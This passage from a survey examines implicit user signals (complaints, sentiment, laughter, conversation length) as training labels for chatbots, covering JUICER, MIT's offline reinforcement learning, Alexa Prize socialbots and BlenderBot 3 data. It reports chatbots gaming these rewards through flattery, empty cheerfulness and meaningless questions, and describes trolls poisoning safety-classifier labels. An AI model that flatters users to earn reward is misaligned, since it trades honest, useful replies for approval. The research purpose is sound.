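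On FITS, the next message raised balanced accuracy from about 75% to about 95%. On the public conversations, Shi and colleagues emphasise the rise in balanced F1 from 64.77 to 71.24, but the same table shows that balanced accuracy rose by only 3 points and stayed close to the level of guessing. With only 923 replies, a 3-point difference could be due to chance.

### Why the public gave a weaker signal

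FITS workers were told to write what was wrong whenever they marked a reply as bad, so a complaint followed each one. These complaints don't read like chat either. One worker told the chatbot, "Try using a more specific query". Another said that the search results listed at least one necessary supply and that the chatbot would find others if it read further. A classifier only needs to tell such notes from ordinary conversation, which is not hard.

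*BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes feedback from visitors to the public site as optional. A visitor could click a thumb and, after a thumbs-down, choose a reason. The chatbot would then apologise and sometimes ask what it could have done better. Some of the public complaints that Shi and colleagues print, such as the suggestion that the chatbot could have said good night, read like answers to that question. Visitors who got a poor reply could also change the subject or leave. Xu, Ung and colleagues had already warned that people who use a chatbot by choice differ from paid workers and might be put off by requests for detailed feedback.

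The public also included people trying to provoke the chatbot. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers judge users' messages in a sample of BlenderBot 3 conversations. The crowdworkers judged 31% of the messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of those were rude or inappropriate. Users can easily insult the chatbot after a good reply, so an insult doesn't necessarily mean the reply was bad.

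The labels in the two tests also came from different people. In FITS, the worker who wrote the complaint also rated the reply. On the public data, crowdworkers who had not taken part in the conversation labelled the replies, and they often disagree with users. Xu, Ju and colleagues found that crowdworkers rated as good 53.2% of the replies that public users had marked as nonsensical, and 38.4% of those marked as off topic. Some of the classifier's apparent errors may therefore be cases where it classified the user's reaction correctly but the crowdworkers disagreed with the user. Testing against users' own reports of satisfaction, such as those Saito and colleagues collected, avoids this problem.

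The instruction to write feedback can't explain the whole loss, because the classifier that never saw the next message also dropped, from about 75% to 56.6%. Part of the loss must come from moving to a different chatbot, with different topics and judges. The instruction better explains why the next message added 21 points on FITS but only 3 on the public data. Shi and colleagues would have had to train on public conversations as well to separate these effects.

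### Correcting and reusing bad replies

The classifier labels the 80% of replies without ratings, and a second model, the reply corrector, rewrites the bad ones. The corrector takes the conversation, the bad reply and the user's complaint as input. Its training data combines 1,376 corrections written by FITS workers with self-corrections, which are cases where the chatbot's next reply after a complaint was good. Adding the self-corrections raised the word overlap (F1 score) between the corrector's output and corrections written by people from 17.10 to 21.41 on the validation data.

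In one FITS conversation, a user asked which two sides fought in the Wars of the Roses, and the chatbot answered the English and the French. The user replied that the search results gave a different answer, and the corrector wrote that the war was between the houses of York and Lancaster. The corrector did somewhat worse without the complaints, with an overlap of 18.36 instead of 20.20 on the main test. Besides the complaint, it also has the search results that the workers picked out.

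Some complaints, such as "You are talking nonsense!", show that a reply failed but not how to fix it. To filter these out, Shi and colleagues compared the meaning of each complaint with that of the chatbot's next reply. If the two were similar, they assumed the chatbot had been able to use the complaint and kept the case, which left about 62% of the cases.

For each bad reply, the corrector writes 60 candidates and the classifier picks the one it rates highest. As a scorer, the classifier reached only about 75% on FITS. It rated at least one candidate as satisfactory for 99.96% of the bad replies, but this is weak evidence that the corrections are good, since a scorer that makes many errors will probably approve at least one of 60 attempts. On the public data, one correction for a user who wanted to make the best pizza included the advice that "the best sauce is fresh basil".

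Finally, Shi and colleagues retrained BlenderBot 2, an earlier Meta chatbot, on the good replies and the corrections. They trained one version with DIRECTOR, a method that also learns from bad replies. It gives the model a second output, which scores each possible next word and steers the model away from words typical of bad replies. Crowdworkers then talked to each chatbot, marked every reply as good or bad and gave a final rating out of 5.

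| Chatbot | Good replies | Final rating | Word overlap with human corrections, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 2 | 33.2% | 3.09 | 15.3 |
| Trained on the 20% of corrections written by people | 39.4% | 2.89 | 17.9 |
| JUICER | 41.9% | 3.06 | 18.5 |
| JUICER with DIRECTOR | 45.5% | 3.34 | 17.7 |

JUICER raised the share of good replies by 8.7 points over the original model, but 6.2 points came from the human corrections alone. Its final rating was no better than the original's until DIRECTOR was added. The best result came close to the 47.0% good replies that Xu, Ung and colleagues reached with all the FITS labels, so JUICER recovered much of the value of the hidden ratings, at least where every bad reply had a written complaint.

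Most of the benefit of using the complaints in training came from the model-written corrections. When Shi and colleagues trained on the replies that the classifier had marked as good, but without those corrections, word overlap on new topics was 17.9, the same as with the human corrections alone. Adding the model-written corrections raised it to 18.5.

They also trained BlenderBot 2 to predict the complaints themselves, an approach based on that of Hancock and colleagues. With 20% of the data, word overlap on new topics fell from 15.3 to 13.7. When Xu, Ung and colleagues had done the same with all the complaints, word overlap rose to 16.8 and the share of good replies rose from 33.2% to 37.0%. So predicting feedback may need a lot of data before it helps.

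Shi and colleagues acknowledge that JUICER assumes users complain after every bad reply, and that if users don't, the classifier may be much less accurate and the later steps may work less well. They also assume users mean well. They ran the final comparison with crowdworkers, so it does not show whether the method would improve a chatbot that learns from the public.

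## Users' sentiment, laughter and word counts as rewards in offline reinforcement learning

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Natasha Jaques and colleagues at MIT scored each chatbot reply partly by what the user wrote next, then used reinforcement learning to train a chatbot to earn higher scores. Jaques, Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with more than three times as much data in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (2020). The trained chatbots drew happier messages from users than the original model did, but users rated the trained chatbots much lower.

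### Collecting the conversations

The group put more than 40 chatbots on a website where people could talk to them live, as described in *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems* (Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues, 2019). The chatbots only made small talk, learned from film scripts or casual conversations on Reddit. They were tiny by current standards, with about 77 million parameters in the version behind the main 2020 results. Users could click an up or down arrow beside any reply, and rated the chatbot at the end. The site also showed users the emotion its software detected in their messages, so some may have guessed that their tone mattered.

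The 2019 study trained on 14,232 pairs of a user message and a reply. The 2020 study collected 46,061 and kept 45,179 after removing profanity, one-character messages and invalid input. The people chatting were online task workers in the United States, so they were again paid users.

Jaques and colleagues trained their model offline, meaning that it learned from stored conversations without talking to anyone during training. They wanted to test the chatbot before it could learn bad behavior from the public. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also gives a practical reason for training this way. A chatbot that learns by talking to people produces mostly nonsense at first, and few people will keep talking to it.

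### The rewards

Jaques and colleagues wrote 30 reward functions. Some measure the user's messages, some measure only the chatbot's text, and some compare the two. These are the main ones, with their weights in the combined reward of 2020.

| Reward | Calculated from | How it works | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| User sentiment | User's next message | A model trained on tweets predicts which of 64 emojis fit the message, and the positive ones raise the score | 0.10 |
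| User laughter | User's next message | Counts strings such as "ha" and "lol" | 0.10 |
| Words written | User's next message | Counts the words | Not used |
| Sentiment change | User's messages | Checks whether the happiest message came after the unhappiest | Not used |
| Conversation length | Whole conversation | Counts the turns and gives later replies more credit | Not used |
| Similar meaning | Both sides | Compares the reply with the user's message | 0.15 |
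| Shared words | Both sides | Counts words in common | 0.15 |
| Questions | Chatbot's reply | Half a point for a question word, half for a question mark | 0.10 |
| Chatbot sentiment | Chatbot's reply | The same emoji model | 0.10 |
| Less repetition | Chatbot's replies | Two rewards, one for each reply and one for the conversation | 0.15 each |

To choose which of the 30 rewards to train the chatbot on, the researchers checked which were higher for upvoted replies than for downvoted ones. Of the rewards based on the user's messages, they kept only sentiment and laughter. Conversation length was no higher for upvoted replies.

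Word counts had looked more promising at the level of whole conversations. Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared the 100 best-rated conversations with the 100 worst and found that people wrote longer messages in the better ones. They also found that many users left soon after writing something negative. Message length may reflect how the conversation is going more than the quality of the latest reply, which could be why word count wasn't on the final list. Meta's researchers later tried both length and sentiment on BlenderBot's public conversations.

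### Why offline training overrates unfamiliar replies

The chatbot writes one word at a time, choosing from a vocabulary of 20,000. Q-learning, the method that Jaques and colleagues adapted, trains a network to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward if the chatbot adds word $a$ when the conversation and the reply so far are $s$. Training moves each estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

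where $r$ is the reward received, $s'$ is the text after the word has been added, $a'$ is any possible next word, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The problem comes from taking the maximum over the estimated values of possible next words. Suppose the reply so far is "I'm glad you", and every continuation has a true value of 1. Many replies in the logs continue with "like" or "asked", so the network's estimates for those words are close, say 1.1 and 0.9. No reply in the logs continues with "purple", and the network's estimate for it happens to be 3. The maximum is therefore 3, and training uses it to update the estimates for the earlier words, which become too high as well.

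If a chatbot overestimated the reward for saying "I'm glad you purple", it could say this to people, get a puzzled answer and lower its estimate. A chatbot trained offline can't make this correction. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this extrapolation error. In tests with a simulated hopping robot, they trained two learners on the same data, but only one of them collected it. The other did much worse in every trial. A learner trained only on an expert's data soon abandoned the expert's behaviour for actions it had wrongly estimated to be better.

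### Penalising departures from a pretrained model

A language model already knows that "purple" is an unlikely word here. Jaques and colleagues therefore started from a pretrained chatbot and trained a copy of it to maximise

$$L(q) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{q(\tau)}[r(\tau)]}{c} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(\tau)\,\|\,p(\tau)\big].$$

Here $\tau$ is a sequence of words, $q(\tau)$ is its probability under the model in training, and $p(\tau)$ is its probability under the fixed pretrained model. $r(\tau)$ is the total reward for the sequence, and $\mathbb{E}_{q(\tau)}$ is the average over sequences from the model in training. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two models are. The constant $c$, which was 2 in the 2020 experiments, sets the weight of the reward relative to the penalty. Multiplying everything by $c$ gives the penalised objective from the first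 section, with $c$ in place of $\beta$.

For a single word, the objective becomes

$$\frac{r(s,a)}{c} + \log p(a \mid s) - \log \pi(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the word. The second term favours words the pretrained model finds likely. The third discourages the model from putting all its probability on a few words.

If only one word remains to be chosen, the best policy under the penalty is proportional to $p(a \mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/c}$. Suppose the pretrained model gives "like" a probability of 60%, "asked" 39.99% and "purple" 0.01%, but "purple" mistakenly has the highest estimated reward. Ordinary Q-learning would choose "purple" every time. With the penalty and the same estimates, the chatbot would choose it about 3 times in 10,000. A large enough overestimate could still make "purple" a likely choice.

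As a second safeguard, the method estimates the value of the next word five times, each time with different parts of the network switched off at random, and uses the lowest estimate. Words with unstable estimates therefore receive lower values.

*Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) cites the 2019 work as one of its sources for this now-standard penalty. Some recent training of reasoning models omits the penalty, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes. The same paper argues that the penalty limits the damage a flawed reward can do but does not fix the reward itself. The ratings at MIT are a good example of this.

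### How people rated the trained chatbots

In 2019, 90 raters gave 718 ratings, and in 2020, 80 new raters gave 600. In the second study, raters had to exchange at least six messages with a chatbot before rating it. They scored quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy from 1 to 7 each, so the total runs from 5 to 35. The trained chatbots in this table all used a combination of rewards.

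| Chatbot | Total, 2019 | Total, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, no reinforcement learning | 18.59 | 16.03 |
| Penalty, standard Q-learning | 13.98 | 12.18 |
| Penalty, Q-learning with a softer maximum | 14.67 | 11.30 |
| Fujimoto and colleagues' method, adapted to words | 10.58 | 10.17 |
| Q-learning without a penalty | 11.91 | 8.70 |

The two studies started from different pretrained models, so only scores in the same column are comparable. In the 2020 study, the penalty had a statistically significant advantage over the other forms of offline training. Without the penalty, the model drifted further from the pretrained one throughout training.

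But users rated every trained chatbot below the pretrained model. In 2020, the chatbot with the penalty and the softer maximum had the highest score for positive user reactions, which the training was meant to increase. It scored 0.25 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.04 below average for the pretrained model, but its total rating was 4.7 points lower than the pretrained model's. Users also gave the pretrained model more upvotes than they gave any trained chatbot.

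Diversity fell the most, from 4.05 to 2.65 and 2.30 in the two chatbots with the penalty. Jaques and colleagues suggest that with so little data the chatbots settled on a narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards. The researchers tried three sets of reward weights. They also chatted with versions from three points in training and kept the best, which should, if anything, have helped the trained chatbots.

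### Single rewards compared with votes

Both studies also trained chatbots on one reward at a time, always with the penalty. About 40 to 45 people rated each chatbot, and the 95% confidence intervals extend roughly 1.5 to 2 points on either side of the total.

| Reward | Calculated from | Total, 2019 | Total, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User sentiment | User | 15.40 | 14.40 |
| User laughter | User | 12.98 | 14.28 |
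| Words written | User | 13.70 | – |
| Sentiment change | User | 13.60 | – |
| Conversation length | Conversation | 13.57 | – |
| Questions | Chatbot | 14.71 | 14.05 |
| Chatbot sentiment | Chatbot | – | 12.05 |
| Less repetition | Chatbot | – | 15.48 |
| Shared words | Both | – | 14.60 |
| Similar meaning | Both | 12.43 | 12.85 |
| Upvotes and downvotes | Explicit feedback | 13.00 | 14.53 |
| None (pretrained model) | – | 18.59 | 16.03 |

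(The two studies used different models to measure similar meaning.)

No reward based on the user's messages raised ratings above those of the pretrained model. Among these rewards, sentiment did best in both years. In 2019 it scored 2.4 points higher than the votes. That is about twice the standard error of the difference, but it is weaker evidence because sentiment was the best of several rewards. In 2020 it scored 0.13 points lower than the votes. Laughter was level with the votes in 2019 and slightly behind in 2020. The number of words was 0.7 points ahead of the votes in its only test, well within the margin of error.

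The 2020 paper nevertheless concludes that implicit signals outperform votes. On the single question about quality, the chatbot trained on user sentiment scored 2.60 and the one trained on votes scored 2.53, but each score has a margin of error of about half a point. Jaques and colleagues explain that people voted too rarely, even when asked to, to provide enough training data. That is a good reason to want a signal that every reply produces, but the ratings don't show that sentiment trained a better chatbot than votes did.

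In the 2020 experiments, the best single reward was for less repetition, which does not depend on the user's messages. The chatbot trained on it scored within about half a point of the pretrained model.

### What the chatbots learned to do

The reward for questions produced the strangest behaviour. Without the penalty, the chatbot did almost nothing except ask questions, and it filled every message to the maximum length with phrases such as "where did you say to me?". Jaques and colleagues attribute this to overestimating unfamiliar replies. The reward probably contributed too, because it is given for a question word and a question mark whether or not the question makes sense.

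The rewards from users' messages changed the chatbots' tone. The chatbot trained to make users laugh became extremely supportive and cheerful, and in 2019 the one trained to get more words from users became more polite. The researchers noticed the shift and wrote lists of phrases to measure it, including compliments such as "you are beautiful". In one printed exchange, a user asks a chatbot trained with the penalty what's up. It wishes the user a great day, and the user thanks it for being sweet. The chatbot doesn't answer the question, but the user's thanks would earn it a positive sentiment reward.

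Of the eight chatbots trained on single rewards in 2020, the one trained to sound positive drew the most positive reactions from users but received the lowest total rating. People tend to answer friendliness with friendliness, so a user's warm message may only be a response to the chatbot's warmth. Jaques and colleagues accept that some applications may need a polite, positive chatbot even if users find its conversation worse. They leave open which rewards would improve people's ratings of general conversation.

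## Sentiment and complaints in Alexa Prize conversations

The people who chatted with MIT's bots were doing a paid online task. The Alexa Prize, a yearly competition that Amazon launched in 2016, gave researchers conversations with members of the public who were neither paid nor given a task. University teams built "socialbots", chatbots for friendly conversation on any topic. An Alexa customer who said "Alexa, let's chat" reached one of the bots, talked for as long as they liked, and could then rate the conversation from 1 to 5.

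The Alexa Prize's goal was a 20-minute conversation rated at least 4 out of 5. Stanford's 2019–2020 entry, Chirpy Cardinal, averaged 3.6, and its median conversation lasted 2 minutes 16 seconds. *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon, 2018) reports that users rated fewer than half of the conversations in the 2017 competition. A single rating for a whole conversation also can't show which reply went wrong, but the user's next message might.

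### What dissatisfied users said

*Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot* (See and Manning, 2021) studies the part of Chirpy Cardinal that talked about users' days, feelings, families and food. This part used a medium-sized version of the language model GPT-2, which generated 20 candidate replies on each turn. The bot normally sent the longest one that contained a question. The team saved 393,841 examples, each with the conversation history, the reply and the user's next message, and sorted dissatisfied messages into eight types.

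| Type of message | Example | Estimated share of next messages |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the conversation | "end the conversation please" | 3.68% |
| Asks what the bot means | "what do you mean" | 2.28% |
| Is obscene or offensive | "will you talk dirty" | 1.54% |
| Asks for another topic | "change the subject" | 0.59% |
| Criticises the bot | "you're bad at this" | 0.56% |
| Complains of being misheard or ignored | "that's not what i said" | 0.24% |
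| Objects to a personal question | "none of your business" | 0.11% |
| Complains of repetition | "you already said that" | 0.03% |
| Any of these | | 11.56% |

(A separate classifier estimated the last row, so it is larger than the sum of the others.)

The most common type of complaint, ending the conversation, is also the most doubtful, because every user has to leave at some point. See and Manning included it because they considered it a strong sign of a recent bad reply.

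Their existing text patterns for the most common complaints were precise but missed many others. So one annotator labelled 3,240 messages, and a nearest-neighbour classifier handled the rest. It finds the labelled messages closest in meaning to a new one and returns the share that express dissatisfaction. For the "any" category it uses seven neighbours, so a message with three complaints among them scores 3/7, or about 0.43.

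### Most mistakes drew no complaint

To find what caused the complaints, See and Manning had an annotator check replies for errors without seeing the user's reaction. In a random sample of 100 replies, 53 contained at least one error. Users expressed dissatisfaction in their next message after only 8 of those 53 (15%). This is slightly above the estimated 11.56% for all replies, but the sample is too small to measure the difference. Some users helped the bot instead, including one who explained how to clean a room by saying, "you pick things up and put them away".

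Users tolerated repetition least, and it predicted six of the eight types of dissatisfaction. Logical errors predicted none of them. These are replies that stay on topic but make no sense, such as "I'm sorry to hear that" to someone who plans to visit their grandmother. When the user had spoken clearly and had not yet complained, logical errors were the most common error, at 17.4% of replies. A label based on complaints would count most of these replies as good.

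Users also complained after replies that had nothing wrong with them. Objections to personal questions had little to do with the bot's errors. Some users asked whether the bot was spying on them when it asked what they were doing that day. The annotator found no error behind 28% of the complaints about repetition, perhaps because the bot had repeated something from earlier in the conversation. Users who had already complained without getting a proper response were more likely to be offensive later, even after a good reply.

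### Predicting a complaint

In See and Manning's illustration, Chirpy asks how the user is, and the user mentions that their cat threw up on the couch. The user says "what" if Chirpy answers "did you get a new cat?" and "yeah" if it asks whether they cleaned it up. A scorer should be able to distinguish Chirpy's two possible replies before Chirpy sends either.

They trained one on 315,072 of their examples. Write $k(u)$ for the nearest-neighbour score of the next message and $d(c,x)$ for the scorer's prediction from the history and the reply. Training minimises

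$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(d(c_i,x_i)-k(u_i)\big)^2 .$$

A high score here is bad, because it means that a complaint is likely.

On new examples, the scorer's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.30 with the automatic labels, where 0 means that two measures are unrelated and 1 means that they rise together perfectly. The correlation with the annotator's own labels for dissatisfaction was similar, at 0.28, so the main obstacle was that users' reactions are hard to predict, rather than errors in the automatic labels.

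The scorer relied more on the state of the conversation than on the reply. A version given only the history reached 0.25, and one given only the reply reached 0.23. The full scorer's predictions correlated at 0.26 with whether the user had already complained and at 0.21 with whether the user's last message was unclear. Their correlation with whether the reply contained an error was close to zero, at 0.022. Most of what the scorer learned from the reply concerned questions. "What happened?" and "What are you doing?" preceded more complaints than "Did you have fun?", partly because the bot often repeated the first two after an unclear or negative answer.

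See and Manning then used the scorer to choose replies. They took 400 conversation histories and removed those in which the user was unclear or already dissatisfied, since the bot could rarely respond well to them. For each of the remaining 270, the bot wrote 20 candidate replies. One evaluator, without knowing which was which, compared the reply with the lowest predicted dissatisfaction to a random one of the other 19. The evaluator preferred the scorer's choice in 46.3% of cases and the random reply in 35.6%, and had no preference in 18.1%. The preference for the scorer's choice was statistically significant (p = 0.03).

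See and Manning suggest that a scorer that misses the bot's errors could still pick better replies because all 20 candidates follow the same history. The scorer's heavy reliance on earlier complaints then raises or lowers all their scores together, and what it has learned about replies decides the order. This is a good reason to use such a scorer to rerank replies, and to be more careful about using it to compare replies across conversations. The test was modest, with one judge and no users, and its baseline was a random reply instead of the longest question, which Chirpy was actually sending.

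### Sentiment as the label

See and Manning considered using the user's sentiment but decided against it. A user might be unhappy about a sick cat, for example, and sentiment classifiers don't usually distinguish that from unhappiness with the chatbot. A good conversation may also have to include bad news.

A team at Amazon tried sentiment anyway. In *What is wrong with you?*, they scored each user message with a model that uses both the sound of the voice and the words. The score runs from −3 (very negative) to 3 (very positive). In the paper's example, the user reacts badly to a reply, the model scores the reaction at −1.97, and this number becomes the label for the reply. A second version also counts whether the user stopped:

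$$q_i = s_{i+1} + e_{i+1}.$$

Here $q_i$ is the label for reply $i$, $s_{i+1}$ is the sentiment of the next message, and $e_{i+1}$ is 1 if the user continues the conversation and 0 if the user ends it. With a sentiment of −1.97, the label is −0.97 if the user stays and −1.97 if the user leaves. Leaving therefore lowers the label as much as a one-point drop in sentiment. A slightly annoyed user who keeps talking (−0.5 + 1 = 0.5) produces a higher label than a friendly goodbye (0.3 + 0 = 0.3).

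The team trained scorers on 6,215 conversations with the public to predict these labels from the conversation history and the reply. For comparison, they trained another scorer on 500 conversations in which an annotator had marked each reply as appropriate or not, and ran five published metrics that need no reference answer. FED, the metric most similar to their approach, also judges a reply by possible follow-up messages, but uses a fixed set of them. The table gives each method's correlation with annotators' judgements of single replies.

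| Method | Voice, public (132 conversations) | Voice, paid testers (87) | Text (119) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUBER | −0.08 | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| BERT-RUBER | 0.01 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| PONE | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| PredictiveEngagement | −0.11 | −0.06 | −0.11 |
| FED | −0.01 | −0.03 | 0.11 |
| Scorer trained on annotators' labels | 0.29 | 0.23 | −0.01 |
| Scorer trained on sentiment | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
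| Scorer trained on sentiment plus stopping | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The rival metrics, which were designed for written conversations, did no better than chance on voice conversations and little better on text. The scorer trained on annotators' labels did best only on the kind of conversation it was trained on, and it had far less training data than the others. Adding the stop signal helped on both sets of voice conversations and slightly hurt on text. The team did not report a scorer trained on stopping alone, so the results don't show how well that signal works without sentiment.

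These correlations are weak, even the best in the column. A correlation of 0.35 accounts for about 12% of the variation in the annotators' judgements, and 0.22 for about 5%. The annotators did not agree closely with each other, at least on the text conversations, where Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.31.

The sentiment scorers sometimes overrated poor replies, as one would expect from a label based on mood. In one text conversation, the chatbot says that the television judge Judge Judy makes $123,000 per episode, the user asks how much Oprah made, and the chatbot answers "she gets paid $ 123". Annotators gave this answer the lowest mark, but the sentiment scorer rated it fairly highly. In a voice conversation, both sentiment scorers gave a high score to a reply that ignored the user's request.

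An earlier paper by the same team, *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2021), used a language model to write the user's next message and then measured that message's sentiment. In another version, the model wrote the kind of feedback users leave after a conversation. On the public voice conversations, the two versions correlated with annotators' judgements of replies at 0.05 and 0.07, compared with 0.17 for a scorer that did not generate any text. The comparison favours that scorer, because 0.17 is the best result from several set-ups trained on different labels, including the annotators' own. Ghazarian and colleagues suspect that the generated messages were poor or were not a good guide to the quality of the reply.

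Tone of voice seems to matter for this kind of label. A text-only sentiment model that the Amazon team tried marked a plain "no" as negative even when the user was just answering a question. Meta had only typed messages when it tried sentiment and joy as labels for BlenderBot's replies.

### Good replies and good conversations

The average of annotators' labels for single replies mostly doesn't match the rating that the user gives at the end, which suggests that the labels don't fully measure what users care about. In the public conversations from *What is wrong with you?*, the average of an annotator's marks for the replies correlated at 0.50 with an annotator's rating of the whole conversation, but at only 0.16 with the user's own rating. The average sentiment of the user's messages correlated at 0.48 with the annotator's rating and 0.38 with the user's. The annotators read a transcript,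 so they could look back at earlier turns but could not hear the user's tone, while users heard everything once and may have forgotten the beginning.

The 0.38 may be too high. In *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations*, Kim, Levy and Liu described the sentiment model that the Amazon team used and tested it on 6,308 rated conversations. The average sentiment of a conversation correlated with the user's rating at 0.19, and the sentiment of a single message at 0.07. On a smaller set where people scored the sentiment by ear, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.10. Some drop from conversations to messages is inevitable because each conversation has many messages and only one rating.

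Kim and colleagues also tested the distinction that See and Manning wanted. Their annotators scored how pleased users sounded with Alexa separately from how positive they sounded in general. Pleasure with Alexa predicted ratings slightly better than general positivity when people did the scoring (0.28 against 0.26), and slightly worse when the model did (0.17 against 0.19). So unhappiness about other things may not be what limits sentiment as a signal, at least in these conversations.

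Users' ratings are hard for other people to predict. When Kim and colleagues asked annotators to guess them, the guesses correlated with the real ratings at 0.22. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020) compared an expert's ratings of Alexa Prize conversations with the users' own and found a kappa of 0.13, which rose only to 0.22 when the scale was reduced to low and high. The expert rated 56% of the conversations low, while the users rated 40% low. Ordinary Alexa requests are much easier to judge. In a small study with eight users and set goals, *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* found a correlation of 0.76 between annotators' ratings of single responses and the users' own. Both the user and the annotator can tell whether a requested timer was set, but a chat about weekend plans has no such clear result to check.

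Some teams instead gave every reply the score of its whole conversation. Shalyminov and colleagues, who built Heriot-Watt University's bot, trained one scorer on users' ratings and another on conversation length. They tested how often each picked a reply that users had praised over a random one. With 500,000 training examples, the rating scorer did so 84.7% of the time and the length scorer 82.4%. The length scorer could also be trained on unrated conversations, and with up to a million examples it reached 87%.

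This was an easy test, because a random reply from another conversation often doesn't fit. Conversation length was also nearly unrelated to ratings, with a correlation of 0.11. It correlated at 0.67 with the number of turns in which users praised the bot and at 0.49 with the number in which they complained, and longer conversations give users more chances to do both. Shalyminov and colleagues had to remove some extremely long conversations in which users were repeating themselves.

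### Pauses and misheard words

*Offline and Online Satisfaction Prediction in Open-Domain Conversational Systems* (Choi, Ahmadvand and Agichtein, 2019) presents ConvSAT, a model that estimates after each turn whether the user is satisfied. ConvSAT was built from 5,044 rated conversations with Emory University's bot. Besides the words of the recent conversation, it uses measurements such as how long the user paused before speaking, how often they changed topic, and the speech recogniser's confidence score.

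ConvSAT matched annotators' labels for 79.3% of turns, compared with 77.3% without the behavioural measurements. The user's longest pause was one of the strongest behavioural signals. Choi and colleagues suggest that a user may hesitate because the reply made no sense or left them with nothing to say. Hesitation can also cause the next failure, since Alexa is more likely to cut off someone who pauses.

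Speech recognition errors matter because the chatbot's reply can get blamed for them. In Emory's logs, "Aston Martin" was transcribed as "Ask Tony Martin". A Chirpy user's plan for the day was transcribed as "maybe go to cost coat", presumably a trip to Costco. In See and Manning's random sample, the user's last message was unclear in 22 of 100 cases because of recognition errors, background noise or the user's hesitation. Chirpy tended to answer such messages by inventing something the user might have said, or with a vague question such as "What is it?". If the user then objects, "that's not what i said", the complaint counts against the reply, even though no reply could reliably have been right.

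Annotators also struggle with these cases. See and Manning's two annotators agreed fairly well on whether a reply contained an error when the user had been clear (0.68 on a scale like kappa's), but hardly at all when the user had been unclear (0.08). To make ConvSAT more robust, Choi and colleagues had it also read words letter by letter, so that it could connect "Mac Lauren" with "McLaren", which raised its accuracy by 0.1 points.

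## How Meta turned BlenderBot users' replies into training labels

In 2023 Meta published more than 353,000 conversations between its chatbot BlenderBot 3 and members of the public, which Xu and colleagues describe as about ten times as many as in earlier releases. In a paper posted that year and published in 2024, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University used these conversations to test whether users' next messages could improve a chatbot without anyone rating its replies. They wrote simple rules that mark a past reply "good" or "bad" based on the message that followed it, trained one scorer for each rule, and used each scorer to choose the replies of a smaller BlenderBot. Only the rule changed between experiments, so the results show how much the choice of signal matters.

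### The public conversations

BlenderBot 3 had 175 billion parameters and could search the internet. Adults in the United States could talk to it on the public website if they agreed that Meta might publish the conversations, though a checkbox let them exclude individual conversations. Pang and colleagues used messages from August 2022 to January 2023, with 3.1 million each from the chatbot and its users.

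Visitors were unpaid and had no assigned task, and some came to make trouble. After the launch, many conversations turned to divisive politics, or to Facebook, Meta and its chief executive. Hostile conversations were much rarer in a small trial that Meta advertised before the press coverage began. The reactions in the logs therefore partly reflect the publicity around the launch.

Xu and colleagues used a safety classifier to split the 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months into adversarial and non-adversarial ones. They counted a conversation as adversarial if the classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, a cut-off they admit is fairly arbitrary. Crowdworkers then judged a sample of about 13,000 messages, and the percentages below come from their judgments.

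| | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Number of conversations | 167,509 | 60,128 |
| Messages per conversation | 22.1 | 25.2 |
| Words per user message | 10.7 | 9.3 |
| Good user messages | 75.4% | 45.5% |
| Inappropriate user messages | 4.8% | 23.0% |
| Good chatbot replies | 85.5% | 77.2% |

The chatbot's replies were 8 points worse in the adversarial conversations, but the users' messages were 30 points worse. A label calculated from the user's message will therefore often depend more on the user than on the chatbot's reply. Adversarial conversations also lasted slightly longer, so a rule that rewards a reply for keeping the conversation going would slightly favour replies to adversarial users.

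### What trolls do to training data

Ju and colleagues measured how much such users can harm a model that learns from them. They took messages that crowdworkers had labelled safe or unsafe, assigned about ten to each imaginary user, and falsified some of the labels. A "helper" labels every message correctly, while a "troll" mislabels messages 80% of the time. A safety classifier trained on 200 messages from helpers had an error rate of 4%, compared with 31% when half the users were trolls.

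Trolls tend to misbehave repeatedly, which makes them easier to detect. Ju and colleagues trained a classifier on part of the data, had it predict the labels of the rest, and looked for disagreements with the users' labels. Write $f(m)$ for the probability that the classifier gives to the label the user chose for message $m$. One of their methods scores each message as

$$\text{score}(m) = \alpha f(m) + (1-\alpha)\, g(m),$$

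where $g(m)$ is the average of $f$ over the same user's other messages and $\alpha$ sets how much the message itself counts. Messages with low scores are dropped from training. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and a message has $f(m) = 0.6$. It scores 0.75 if the user's other messages average 0.9, but only 0.4 if they average 0.2. A cut-off of 0.5 would keep it in the first case and drop it in the second.

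This method cut the error rate from 31% to 15%. Removing all messages from the most suspicious users, then suspicious messages from everyone else, cut it to 12%. Filtering messages individually, without considering who wrote them, cut it only to 19%. Even with every falsified label removed, which is possible only when researchers planted them, the error rate was 8%, because less training data remained.

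None of the methods worked against "gaslight" trolls, who write only hard-to-recognise unsafe messages and always label them safe. These trolls produced an error rate of 21%, which most of the filters raised to between 28% and 38%.

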